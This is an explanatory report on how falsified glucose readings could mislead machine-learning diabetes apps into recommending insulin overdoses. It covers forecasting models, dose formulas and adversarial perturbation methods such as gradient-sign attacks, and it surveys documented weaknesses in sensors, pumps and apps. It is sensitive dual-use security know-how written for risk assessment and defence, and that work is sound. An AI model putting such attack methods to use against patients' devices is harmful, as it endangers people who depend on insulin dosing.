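# False glucose readings fed to machine-learning diabetes apps: how such attacks work and what they could do to patients

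## How glucose sensors, prediction models and insulin doses are connected

Many people with diabetes wear a small sensor that sends a glucose value to their phone every few minutes. Software on the phone or a server uses those values to predict future glucose, recommend an insulin dose, or set the dose on a pump. Some of this software uses machine learning, meaning its makers trained it on records of past glucose instead of writing every rule by hand. An attacker who altered the readings while the software was in use could make it predict high glucose in someone whose glucose is normal or low, and that person could then get insulin they do not need. The danger depends on how the sensor, the model and the dose are connected.

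### Glucose, insulin and meters

Glucose is the sugar that blood carries to the body's cells, and insulin is the hormone that lets most of those cells absorb it. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas makes little or no insulin, so people with it have to inject or pump insulin for life. Type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin, accounts for over 90% of cases, according to *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). Many people with type 2 manage without taking insulin, though some eventually need it.

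The insulin dose has to keep glucose within a range. Too little insulin leaves glucose high (hyperglycaemia), which over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Too much causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which when severe can lead to confusion, seizures, coma or death. American sources give glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), while British and many other sources use millimoles per litre (mmol/L); 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL.

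| Range | mg/dL | mmol/L |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically serious hypoglycaemia | below 54 | below 3.0 |
| Hypoglycaemia | below 70 | below 3.9 |
| Usual target range for people wearing a sensor | 70 to 180 | 3.9 to 10.0 |
| Hyperglycaemia when fasting | above 125 | above 6.9 |
| Hyperglycaemia after a meal | above 180 | above 10.0 |

The attack studies use the split between fasting and after-meal limits. One example is *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024), an early demonstration of such an attack.

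People commonly measure glucose at home in two ways. A finger-stick meter tests a drop of blood on a strip and gives one value for that moment. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) has a thin filament under the skin and estimates glucose in the fluid between the cells, typically every one to five minutes. A reading every five minutes gives 288 a day. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *Machine Learning Models for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Patients With Diabetes* that this volume of data made machine learning practical for predicting glucose, since finger-stick readings are too few to train on.

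The CGM value is an estimate that lags slightly behind blood glucose. Glucose takes some minutes to pass from the blood into the surrounding fluid, and Bird and colleagues note that commercial sensors typically smooth their readings over 5 to 15 minutes. A finger-stick meter measures blood directly, so it remains useful as a check.

Insulin is slower still. People on a pump get a steady background flow (basal insulin) plus single larger doses (boluses) for meals and for bringing down a high. Once a bolus is under the skin it works for hours. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, estimate what is left of a dose D after a minutes with a standard formula:

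remaining insulin = D × (1 + a/100) × e^(−a/100)

By that curve, about 88% of a dose has yet to act after one hour, 66% after two, 31% after four and 13% after six. The exact figures vary because pumps use their own curves. Insulin cannot be removed once it has been delivered. Stopping the pump only prevents more from going in, and eating carbohydrate, the usual remedy for an excess, also takes time to work.

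### One reading, from sensor to dose

Suppose the sensor measures 160 mg/dL. It sends that reading by Bluetooth to a phone app, which plots it. In the design that Elnawawy and colleagues describe, the app also sends the reading over the internet to a server, where a machine-learning model combines it with earlier readings, recent insulin and meals. The result appears on the screen as a recommended dose or goes to the pump as a command. The insulin lowers the person's glucose over the next few hours, the sensor measures the lower value, and the cycle repeats.

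Other systems run the calculation on the phone or the pump, without a server. In most systems, products from several companies have to work together. DreaMed Advisor Pro, the app Elnawawy and colleagues used as their example, was compatible with every approved finger-stick meter and nine CGM models, so its maker could not know which devices a given user would connect. False readings can enter at more than one point along the path from glucose measurement to insulin dose.

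### Apps that predict, apps that advise and pumps that dose

What a wrong number can do depends on how much the product does with it.

Some apps only display or predict glucose. Roche's Accu-Chek SmartGuide Predict app gives a general glucose forecast for the next two hours, warns of lows within 30 minutes and estimates the chance of a low during the night. Three machine-learning models run these functions, according to the journal article *Enhancing the Capabilities of Continuous Glucose Monitoring With a Predictive App*. The two-hour forecast uses sensor readings and the user's logbook entries, and Accu-Chek warns that it does not account for unlogged insulin or carbohydrate. The app needs an internet connection and data from a separate CGM app, and Roche tells users to keep a finger-stick meter for calibration and backup.

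An app like this can affect treatment only through what the user decides to do. The conference abstract *Evaluating Glycemic Benefits of an AI-driven Glucose Prediction App* simulated the Roche app on the assumption that people would eat 15 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate after each low-glucose warning. Dexcom, a large CGM maker, has also added AI-generated "glucose insights", which the consultancy Innolitics lists among the AI products that US regulators cleared in the second quarter of 2026. Medtronic's Guardian Connect gives alerts up to an hour before a predicted low, but the review *Harnessing gut-derived bioactives and AI diagnostics* describes its method only as "predictive algorithms", which need not mean machine learning.

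Other products recommend a dose and leave the person to take it. The simplest is the bolus calculator built into many insulin pumps, which does plain arithmetic. DreaMed Advisor Pro uses machine learning and, according to Elnawawy and colleagues, periodically recommends bolus doses. The company has not published which technique it uses, so the researchers had to run their experiment on a publicly available prediction model instead.

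Automated insulin delivery goes furthest in connecting glucose readings to insulin doses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines the controller in such a system as software that automatically adjusts insulin delivery by connecting to a compatible pump and CGM. Control-IQ, a commercial example, raises and lowers the basal flow, can suspend it when it predicts low glucose, and gives correction boluses automatically. Users still request their own meal boluses, so engineers call the system a "hybrid" closed loop. Namazi and Shakeri classify Control-IQ as model-predictive control, which uses a mathematical model to predict glucose and chooses insulin doses accordingly. The model does not have to be trained on data, and the FDA's definition covers controllers with or without a trained model.

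Outsiders often cannot tell which type of algorithm a product uses. The FDA keeps a public *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* with links to each product's regulatory record. Elnawawy and colleagues reviewed the records of 20 such devices from across medicine. Some records did not name the algorithm, so the researchers had to infer it from the device's task. Among the diabetes products described here, Roche's app has the best-documented machine learning, and it leaves insulin dosing to the user.

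### What a forecasting model does

A forecasting model uses a window of recent data to predict glucose, usually 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The data nearly always include past glucose, often insulin doses and the carbohydrate in meals, and sometimes heart rate or step counts. To train the model, developers run it on old records, compare each prediction with the value the sensor later measured, and adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference.

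One common design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It works through the window one time step at a time and carries a set of numbers, called the cell state, from each step to the next. At every step three "gates", each a value between 0 and 1, control what happens to those numbers. The forget gate sets how much of the old state to keep, the input gate how much new information to add, and the output gate how much of the result to pass on:

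new state = (forget gate × old state) + (input gate × new information)

output = output gate × tanh(new state)

Here tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The gates let a large meal from two hours ago keep influencing the forecast while the effect of a brief fluctuation in the readings fades. In the LSTM that Tan and McBeth (2026) built for *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, the output at the last time step is 128 numbers that summarise the whole window, and two further layers turn them into the forecast.

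Much of the research in this field, including work on attacks, uses the same small dataset, OhioT1DM, to train and test models. It contains eight weeks of CGM readings, insulin doses, body-sensor data and self-reported events for each of 12 people with type 1 diabetes (Marling and Bunescu, 2020, *The OhioT1DM Dataset for Blood Glucose Level Prediction*). All 12 used Medtronic pumps and sensors, according to the review *Artificial Pancreas*. The dataset is a convenient benchmark, but 12 people using one manufacturer's equipment do not represent everyone who takes insulin.

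### How accurate the forecasts are

Researchers mostly report two measures of error. Root mean square error (RMSE) squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large errors count for more. Three forecasts off by 10 mg/dL and one off by 50 have an average error of 20 mg/dL but an RMSE of about 26. Mean absolute relative difference (MARD) divides the size of each error by the true value and averages the percentages, so a 20 mg/dL error counts as 20% at a glucose of 100 and 10% at 200.

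MARD was first used to measure sensors against a blood test. Bird and colleagues give 10% to 20% as the usual range of performance thresholds for a CGM. Forecasting papers use MARD to compare predictions with later CGM readings, so the error they report doesn't include the sensor's own error.

*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested eight methods on records from people with type 1 diabetes who use pumps. Each trained network got up to 15 hours of history. The LSTM had an RMSE of 20.06 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 33.41 at 60. The best model, a newer kind of network called a transformer, barely beat it at 19.95 and 33.17. Assuming that glucose would not change gave 26.28 and 41.52. Machine learning therefore cut the error by about a quarter at 30 minutes and a fifth at 60, which is useful but still leaves the predictions imprecise.

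Two other findings from that comparison are relevant to false readings. When Jeffries and colleagues gave the LSTM only glucose data, without insulin or meals, its 30-minute error rose only from 20.06 to 20.59, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the glucose readings. In the lowest glucose range, for predictions up to 30 minutes ahead, extending the recent trend in a straight line was more accurate than every trained model. Low readings are rare in the training data, and mistakes are most dangerous in that range.

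Error figures from different papers can seldom be compared directly. Namazi and Shakeri tested seven trained models on four clinical-trial groups and found 30-minute RMSEs from 12.2 to 24.3 mg/dL. The differences depended more on the patient group than on the model. Tan and McBeth report a MARD of 4.5% for their LSTM at 30 minutes, while Jeffries and colleagues report 10.9% for theirs, on different patients. *GlucoAgent* (2026) points out that even on the same dataset, OhioT1DM, one published RMSE is about half of another, largely because the developers who reported the lower figure averaged errors over the whole half-hour, including the early minutes that are easier to predict, instead of scoring only the 30-minute point.

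A model with a low average error can also give poor warnings of low glucose. Namazi and Shakeri set their models to raise about two false alarms per patient per day and counted how many lows they caught at least 15 minutes ahead. Their average detection rate was 67.6% for most lows, but only 49.5% for lows that began within half an hour of a bolus.

### From a glucose value to a dose

The standard formula for a correction dose, the insulin that brings a high value down, is short:

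dose = (glucose − target) / correction factor − insulin still active

Glucose is the current reading or, in some apps, the forecast. The target is the glucose level the person is aiming for. The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose, and it varies considerably between people. Insulin still active is what remains of earlier doses, which the formula subtracts so that overlapping boluses do not add up to too much insulin.

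If a glucose reading is 250 mg/dL, the target is 110 and the correction factor is 50, the difference of 140 is divided by 50 to give a dose of 2.8 units. If one unit from an earlier bolus is still working, the dose falls to 1.8. An error in the glucose value is divided by the correction factor too, so a typical 30-minute forecast error of 20 mg/dL shifts the dose by 0.4 units, while a reading that is 150 mg/dL too high adds three unneeded units. For comparison, a simulated patient used by Bird and colleagues needed about 6 units for a meal with 75 grams of carbohydrate.

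Namazi and Shakeri tested an alternative to the formula on simulated patients, feeding a forecasting model several possible doses and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. When they changed the basal flow, six of the seven models got the direction of the effect wrong in more than 90% of cases, predicting that extra insulin would raise glucose. This is probably because the controller in the training records gave more insulin whenever glucose was high or rising, so more insulin and higher glucose occurred together. The models did better with boluses, and the best got the direction right 86% of the time, but the doses selected this way were still often poor.

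## What counts as an adversarial input, and the argument that it endangers patients

A forecasting model can receive a wrong glucose value for many reasons, most of which don't involve an attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err, whether the change is large or small. Many other papers use the term only for tiny changes, because much of the interest in the field came from image recognition, where changes too slight for a person to notice could make a program mislabel a picture.

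### The definition

Call the forecasting model f and its input x, the window of recent glucose readings, insulin doses and meals. The attacker replaces x with x′. The attack succeeds if

x′ is in A(x), and f(x′) is in R

where A(x) is the set of inputs the attacker can send in place of x, and R is the range of predictions the attacker wants. In the 2024 experiment by Elnawawy and colleagues, the patient's real glucose is normal or low and R is the hyperglycaemic range, above 125 mg/dL when fasting or 180 after a meal. The attacker can change the CGM readings in x. They can read the logged meals, insulin doses and finger-stick values but cannot change them. Every altered reading has to lie between the lower limit of R and 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the OhioT1DM dataset.

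*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) calls attacks like this, which push a numerical prediction into a chosen range, "semi-targeted". An untargeted attack tries to make the prediction as wrong as possible, and may produce an absurd number that reveals the attack. An attacker who wants to cause an insulin overdose needs a believable forecast that is high enough to call for insulin, but its exact value hardly matters.

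How closely x′ has to resemble x depends on who might notice. Gilmer and colleagues describe five levels of freedom an attacker might have, from making only changes that no human could detect to using any input at all. A patient never sees the true reading, so the false one can be far from it. It only has to look like a real reading, which makes it what Gilmer and colleagues call a "non-suspicious input". The patient could still notice a false reading from other clues, including earlier readings on the graph, how they feel and a finger-stick test.

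These attacks happen at inference time, after the model has been trained. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classes them as evasion and separates them from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training records or the model's parameters. Evasion takes fewer false inputs than poisoning, according to Elnawawy and colleagues. They also note that many systems retrain periodically on recent data, so false readings could later become training data.

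Tampering with the pump is a different kind of attack. In their paper on *GlucOS*, a security-focused insulin delivery system, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) give the example of faulty or malicious pump software that sends a 3-unit command twice. The patient gets 6 units even though every reading and forecast was correct.

### False readings and crafted perturbations

A reading of 250 mg/dL sent in place of 90 would mislead a neural network, a bolus calculator or a doctor. This is plain false data injection, and *ReLUSyn* (Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to research on electric power grids. A crafted perturbation instead exploits how one particular model weighs its inputs, and it can change the reading by much less.

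Suppose an app forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead by extending the trend of the last 15 minutes in a straight line:

forecast = latest reading + 2 × (latest reading − reading 15 minutes earlier)

If both readings are 110 mg/dL, the forecast is 110. If an attacker raises the latest reading to 120 and lowers the earlier one to 100, the forecast rises to 160. Each reading has changed by about 9%, which is within the ordinary error of a CGM.

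A useful test compares the model's error with the simple correction formula's error on the same input. The formula uses only the current reading, so a false 120 in place of 110 adds 0.2 units at a correction factor of 50. The same false reading adds 1 unit to a dose based on the model's forecast, five times as much. The attacker has exploited the way the model responds if its error is much larger than the formula's, and has just supplied false data if the two errors are similar.

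The test detects amplification of any kind, including in methods that use no machine learning, such as the straight-line forecast above. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that adversarial inputs can also fool hand-written programs and people. Some bolus calculators are more complex than the formula. *Advanced Diabetes Management Using Artificial Intelligence and Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* (Vettoretti, Cappon and colleagues, 2020) describes several methods that adjust the dose for how fast glucose is changing, and these would also overreact to a false trend.

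For a neural network, an attacker can calculate which changes matter. The fast gradient sign method works out whether a slight rise in each input would raise or lower the prediction, then moves every input by the same small amount ε in the helpful direction. For an attacker who wants a higher prediction:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the prediction)

A stronger version, projected gradient descent, repeats this in small steps and after each one brings the values back inside the allowed set.

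Kashyap and colleagues used a different calculation to attack a neural network that sets insulin doses. Its 74 inputs were the last 37 glucose values and the last 37 insulin values, at five-minute intervals. Two other networks raised an alarm if the dose fell outside learned limits. Changing all 74 inputs would certainly produce a wrong dose but was impractical. Large changes to two randomly chosen inputs would probably set off the alarm, and small ones might do nothing. So they wrote a program to find the inputs that mattered most and the smallest changes that worked, aiming for doses just under the alarm limit. It found about 7,000 successful attacks in less than a second. These are crafted perturbations in the full sense, but finding them required knowing every weight in the network.

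The altered readings in the 2024 experiment are closer to plain false data. For a patient whose glucose was really 65 mg/dL, the reading had to be raised by at least 60 mg/dL when fasting and 115 after a meal. With a target of 110 and a correction factor of 50, the lowest permitted after-meal reading, 180, would make the simple formula recommend 1.4 units of insulin to someone who needs none.

### What the attacker knows about the model

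A white-box attacker, the kind Kashyap and colleagues assumed, knows the model's structure and parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the resulting predictions. "Grey-box" attackers fall in between and might know the type of network but not its parameters. NIST regards black-box attacks as more practical and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

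One black-box method is trial and error. NIST reports that recent techniques for fooling classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Running 1,000 trials on a patient's own app, at one forecast every five minutes, would take about three and a half days, and the patient might notice. An attacker would do better with a separate copy of the app or a substitute model. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (2020), an early study of attacks on forecasting, found that inputs crafted against one kind of network also worked against others.

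The attacker in the 2024 experiment is black-box, meaning they don't know the model's structure, parameters or training data. But the search tool ranked candidate inputs with a loss function, which scores how close each input came to the attacker's goal. Calculating that score requires predictions from the model or a good stand-in, so the attacker is less limited than "black-box" suggests.

Real attackers may not bother with mathematical optimisation. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images, with no sign of optimisation. The equivalent for a diabetes app would be a plainly false reading.

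### Why false readings have to be plausible

A plausibility constraint keeps x′ within what a human body could produce. Without it, the software might reject an impossible reading, or the patient might notice it. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, assumes that the attacker reads the patient's other data from the phone and makes the false values fit with them. It adds that a plausible false value may look reasonable to a patient who lacks time or clinical context.

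The same constraint helps the defender, since every rule a reading must satisfy makes A(x) smaller. NIST notes that attack methods designed for images often produce impossible inputs in fields where data must follow strict rules.

A false glucose reading also has to keep the same value from one forecast to the next. If a model uses the past hour of data, the 10:00 reading appears in 12 successive forecasts. According to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), most published attacks on forecasting calculate their changes separately for each input, so they could give that one reading 12 different false values. An attacker who alters readings on their way to the app can give each reading only one.

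An attacker can make up for some of this by choosing when to attack. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on live forecasts in which the attacker cannot store the full history or act at every step. They attacked fewer than 10% of time steps, choosing those where the model was confident and the expected error was largest, and increased prediction error up to 2.42-fold.

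Elnawawy and colleagues describe constraints for the 2024 experiment on the range of values and the treatment of missing readings, but not on how fast readings can change. A jump from 90 to 300 mg/dL in five minutes would satisfy these constraints, though no patient's glucose rises that fast. An attack that works under range limits alone might fail against software that also checks the rate of change.

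### Hard cases

Sensors drift with age, and paracetamol or high-dose vitamin C can distort the readings of some types, according to the review *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition*. These errors are not adversarial, because nobody designed them. A constant offset that makes every reading 60 mg/dL too high is a calibration fault if the sensor causes it and false data injection if a person does. The readings are identical in both cases, so software that receives only the readings cannot distinguish them. The offset is not a crafted perturbation, because it also misleads the ordinary correction formula, which would recommend 1.2 units too much insulin at a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit. Unlike a faulty sensor, though, an attacker can choose to introduce the offset when it would do the most harm.

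Lying on a CGM sensor can produce a false low. Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, followed a 10-year-old boy with an automated insulin system for 14 days. Pressure on the sensor led the system to cut his insulin, his glucose frequently rebounded, and his carers gave 18 manual correction doses. These errors were accidental and ran in the opposite direction from the attack, since a false low withholds insulin. The study covers only one child, but it shows that a false reading can change treatment without anyone deciding that it should.

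An attacker could replay old readings, for example by recording a patient's glucose after a large dinner and sending it again on a night when the patient has eaten little. The readings were true measurements from that patient, so they will pass checks on range and rate of change. Replaying them is still false data injection, because they are false for the night they are sent. The formula would also give a wrong result. The replay is most likely to fail a check against the meal and insulin log, which shows no large dinner.

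An error in a user's meal entry directly changes the insulin dose, because the full bolus formula adds the grams of carbohydrate in the meal divided by the grams that one unit of insulin covers. In the trial *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas*, overestimating a 45-gram meal raised the typical bolus from 4.8 to 8.4 units. Most such errors are honest, but some are deliberate. A woman interviewed for *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* entered "fake carbs" so that her open-source insulin system would respond more aggressively. She doesn't count as an adversary because she was trying to get the dose she thought she needed, but someone else who secretly made the same entry to harm her would.

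**Manipulated food.** Venugopalan and colleagues consider an attacker, for instance at a restaurant, who serves the victim a calculated amount of carbohydrate. The victim's glucose changes and the sensor reports it correctly, but the input is still adversarial because the attacker designed it to make the model err. This case also gives the clearest result on the formula test, because the formula would receive a true glucose value and correct for it as usual. If the model recommends a dangerous dose, the fault therefore lies in how the model responds. No plausibility check could reject the readings, since a body did produce them. The attack would be hard to carry out because it requires predicting the victim's digestion as well as the model's behavior. Venugopalan and colleagues list this threat, but the malicious model they simulated multiplied insulin doses by ten.

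### The argument that patients are in danger

The case that false readings endanger patients rests on four premises:

1. Someone can change the readings that the model receives.
2. Plausible changes move the prediction far enough to matter.
3. The prediction changes the patient's treatment.
4. Harm follows before a person or a safeguard intervenes.

All four premises have to be true of the same patient at the same time. A weak wireless link in one company's sensor and an easily fooled model in another company's app endanger only people who use the two together. Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that an attack could cause harm, not how likely anyone is to try one.

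For a given product, **premise 1** is false if the app can verify that each reading came unaltered from the sensor. Manipulated food would get around that check, but the other attacks described here would not. The premise could also be true but matter little. Elnawawy and colleagues assume that the pump and the cloud server are secure, but if the pump is not, an attacker can order an overdose directly and has no reason to deceive the model. Gilmer and colleagues treat such an easier route as a sign that adversarial examples may be the wrong thing to study in that system.

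To refute **premise 2**, researchers would have to show that no plausible set of readings moves the forecast from normal or low into the range that calls for insulin. An average error such as RMSE cannot show this, because it treats a forecast that is 50 mg/dL too low the same as one that is 50 too high, and only the second leads to extra insulin. The premise could hold even for a model that resists crafted perturbations, because the model might still raise its forecast in response to a plainly false high reading, as it should if the reading were true.

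**Premise 3** fails where the forecast never reaches a dosing decision, or where something else determines the dose. This may apply to DreaMed Advisor Pro. Elnawawy and colleagues treat it as a bolus adviser, but Vettoretti and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it recommended changes to therapy settings, which a clinician had to approve before they reached the patient. If so, false readings would have to mislead the clinician too, and would affect the patient through altered settings instead of a single large dose.

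**Premise 4** is false if something reliably stops the overdose or treats it in time. That safeguard has to be independent of the false readings. A low-glucose alarm that uses the same CGM data will not sound while the attacker is sending high values. A fixed limit on the dose would still work. So would a finger-stick test or the patient's own symptoms, if the patient is awake and acts on them.

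## Where false readings could enter the system

To endanger patients, an attacker must be able to change a glucose reading between the sensor and the phone or server. Researchers and government agencies have documented weaknesses at almost every point along that path, but they have shown in only a few cases that an attacker could choose the resulting glucose value.

### From the sensor to the server

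An attacker who alters the sensor controls the reading before any other device receives it. Elnawawy and colleagues cite earlier research on weaknesses in the firmware (built-in software) of commercial glucose meters that would allow this. For CGMs, the best evidence comes from Bird and colleagues at Imperial College London, who used a custom phone app to overwrite a commercial sensor's readings. The sensor kept measuring correctly and reported true values whenever the attack lapsed. Sensors typically shut down when their readings look abnormal or change too fast, but this one did not. The attack needs a phone near the sensor.

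An attacker using electromagnetic interference needs a transmitter close to the device. There is little evidence for this kind of attack. Elnawawy and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Mortazavi and colleagues found that radiation from mobile phones made home glucose meters less accurate. But a less accurate meter doesn't necessarily read high, and an attacker would need it to read high for long enough to prompt a dose.

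*Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025), a review of 76 papers on attacks and defences, describes a closer precedent for deliberate control. Park and colleagues flooded the sensor that tracked fluid in a pump with infrared light so that it ignored real inputs. Over ten minutes, the pump gave up to 3.33 times the intended amount of fluid, or as little as 0.65 times. Steering a glucose sensor to a chosen value would be a different problem.

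In their 2024 attack, Elnawawy and colleagues targeted the Bluetooth link between sensor and phone, which requires an attacker to be within radio range. They relied on BLURtooth, a weakness in how devices that support both classic and low-energy Bluetooth derive the security key for one from the key for the other. The weakness is in Bluetooth itself, not in any one medical product. They altered records in a dataset and assumed that the attacker already controlled the link, rather than exploiting BLURtooth on a real sensor. Niu and Lam list the attack as "experimentally validated", which is true of its effect on the model but not of the Bluetooth step.

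According to Niu and Lam, Reverberi and Oswald found in 2017 that the Dexcom G4, an older CGM, used no cryptography on its radio link. Someone nearby with cheap radio equipment and the skill to work out the message format could track the wearer, jam the signal or forge readings. Newer products generally encrypt their messages and check who sent them, but this protects readings only in transit. If an attacker overwrites the value on the sensor, a secure link will still deliver the false value. An attacker could also alter a reading on the phone, which has to decrypt it before an app can use it.

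Malicious software on the phone can work from any distance once someone has installed it. *Dario Health USB-C Blood Glucose Monitoring System Starter Kit Android Application*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in February 2025, lists flaws in the Android app for a glucose meter, including storing sensitive data without access control. CISA classed the set of flaws as remotely exploitable with low complexity. Niu and Lam add that an attacker who controls the device running the insulin software could also disable the software's alerts. They point out that patients whose CGM has no live display of its own can't easily compare what the sensor measured with what the controller received.

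To attack through the home network, someone needs to be on that network or control the router. Elnawawy and colleagues name routers as a possible entry point but cite no particular flaw. The nearest documented case is another of the Dario weaknesses, missing encryption on traffic to the company's cloud service. Exploit Intel's database entry, *CVE-2025-24849*, describes a potential for "sensitive data manipulation or exposure". According to its severity rating, the attacker must be on a neighbouring network, the attack is complex and the user must take some action, so this flaw is harder to exploit than the summary of the whole advisory suggests.

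An attack on a company's servers may need only an internet connection, and one server can hold the readings of many patients. CISA's Dario advisory covers the servers and database as well as the app. One of the flaws it lists is cross-site scripting, in which a trusted website runs an attacker's code in another person's browser. Most of the listed flaws expose data, but to change a forecast, an attacker would have to alter the readings the model uses, which generally takes more access than viewing them.

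### How a weakness in one device helps an attack on another

A company assessing its own product would usually treat the ability to read a patient's data as a privacy problem. That ability becomes more serious when the patient also has a device whose readings an attacker can change.

Elnawawy and colleagues give the example of a patient whose glucose meter has a flaw that lets an attacker alter readings and whose phone has a flaw that only lets an attacker see data. The phone's flaw looks less serious when the two are assessed separately, but it exposes the patient's meal times, carbohydrate entries and latest insulin dose, which the attacker needs to keep the false readings believable. A false reading of 230 mg/dL would seem plausible an hour after a large logged meal. At three in the morning, with no food since early evening, the same reading might prompt the patient to check it with a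 finger-stick meter. Without access to the log, the attacker has to guess which situation the patient is in.

The same reasoning applies to the pump. Elnawawy and colleagues argue that an attacker who could see the commands sent to it might succeed more often with the same number of false readings or fewer. So a flaw that only reveals a pump's commands is serious for the system as a whole, even if it is minor for the pump's maker.

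Two advisories from 2026 show the two kinds of weakness in separate products. CISA's *Apollo Pharmacy Blood Glucose Monitoring System APG-01 BT* (2026) covers a Bluetooth meter sold in India that sends its readings unencrypted, so anyone in range can read them. The advisory does not describe a way to change them. A second flaw lets a stranger occupy the meter's only Bluetooth connection and keep the owner's phone from connecting. CISA's *Fourth Frontier Frontier X Mobile Application, Frontier X2* (2026) warns that an attacker could change clinical readings on a wearable heart monitor. The Frontier X2 does not measure glucose, so this advisory is evidence only that such flaws still occur in wearable medical devices.

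### The disclosure record for diabetes devices

Much of the public record concerns insulin pumps. Niu and Lam trace it to 2011, when Li and colleagues worked out the complete radio protocol of a commercial insulin system that had no standard cryptography. The next year, an engineer showed at a security conference that an attacker could deliver a fatal dose from 300 feet away. CISA warned in its 2019 advisory *Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm Series Insulin Pumps* that someone near one of these older pumps could change its settings or control its insulin delivery.

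CISA's *Medtronic NGP 600 Series Insulin Pumps* (September 2022) describes a different Medtronic weakness. The 600-series pump exchanges data by radio with a CGM transmitter, a glucose meter and a USB device. Someone nearby could learn parts of the protocol while the patient was pairing these devices, and could then make the pump give too much or too little insulin. CISA judged that this would take advanced technical knowledge, and it knew of no public exploit. Brusco (2022) reported that Medtronic told customers nobody could carry out this attack over the internet. FDAnews' *FDA Issues Cybersecurity Alert on Medtronic MiniMed 600 Series Insulin Pump System* (2022) reported that the company had found the flaw in its own testing and that the FDA knew of no injuries from it.

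This flaw mainly concerns direct control of the pump, but false readings were apparently also a concern. Medtronic told users not to accept, calibrate with or take a bolus based on a blood glucose reading unless authorised care personnel had initiated it.

CISA's severity scores, which run from 0 to 10, are a poor guide to the danger for patients. The 600-series pump flaw, which could cause an overdose, scored 4.8. The Apollo meter's lack of encryption scored 6.5, although it only exposes readings. The formula gives difficult attacks lower scores, and the pump attack is much harder to carry out.

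Companies' fixes vary just as much. SC Media's *Risk to patient safety prompts Medtronic warning for insulin pump* reported that the later 700-series pumps did not have the 600-series flaw, because they communicate by Bluetooth and have no remote bolus feature. For the Dario flaw in cloud traffic, the vulnerability database GCVE reports that the company advises users to update the Android app and that no other action is needed, so Dario presumably dealt with the servers itself.

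| Device | Kind of weakness | Access needed | Remedy on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexcom G4 sensor (2017) | No cryptography on the radio link | Radio range | Researchers proposed encryption and authentication |
| Medtronic 508 and Paradigm pumps (2019) | Poor control over who can send commands | Radio range | Official warnings and recalls, according to Niu and Lam |
| Medtronic 600-series pumps (2022) | Weak protection during pairing | Radio range while pairing | Turn off remote bolus and pair in private; CISA lists no software update |
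| Dario app and servers (2025) | Missing encryption, exposed data and other flaws | Internet or nearby network, depending on the flaw | Update the Android app |
| Apollo meter (2026) | Unencrypted readings; no control over who connects | Bluetooth range | None listed; the company did not respond to CISA |
| Commercial CGM in the Imperial College test (2026) | Readings can be overwritten without the sensor detecting it | A phone near the sensor | Researchers told the manufacturer; they report no fix |

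### The case for doubting that anyone would attack

These disclosures show that an attacker could falsify readings on some products, but they don't show this for the machine-learning apps at issue. Elnawawy and colleagues attacked a model without using a sensor. Bird and colleagues attacked a sensor that sent readings to an open-source controller, which used predefined equations. Neither group passed a false reading from a real sensor into a commercial machine-learning app.

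The survey by Elnawawy and colleagues, which covered three diabetes products that use machine learning, also gives the sceptics some support. For two of the products, WellDoc BlueStar and d-Nav, the researchers found no known weakness in any compatible sensor. The third, One Drop, used no other company's sensors. They argued that attackers could instead use general weaknesses in Bluetooth or internet services. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the public catalogue of security flaws has only a few entries for automated insulin systems. That may be because the systems have few flaws or because few people have looked.

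Elnawawy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had reported a real attack on a blood glucose management system. This still appears to be true. Niu and Lam searched the literature up to February 2025, and the entries they label "real-world" are Medtronic's own notices about weaknesses, not attacks on patients. Bird and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the risks "are not hypothetical", but they cited security research and public advisories, not an attack on a patient. Elnawawy and colleagues say that pacemakers have been breached, but the headline of the news story they cite is about a recall over the risk of hacking.

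The lack of attacks is more significant given the history of insulin pumps. From 2011 onwards, published research showed that some pumps would accept commands from a stranger's radio, a far more direct way to cause an overdose than distorting a forecast with false readings. People did gain unofficial access to diabetes devices in those years, but the ones Niu and Lam describe were patients who used open-source projects such as Nightscout to access their own Dexcom sensors and follow the readings remotely.

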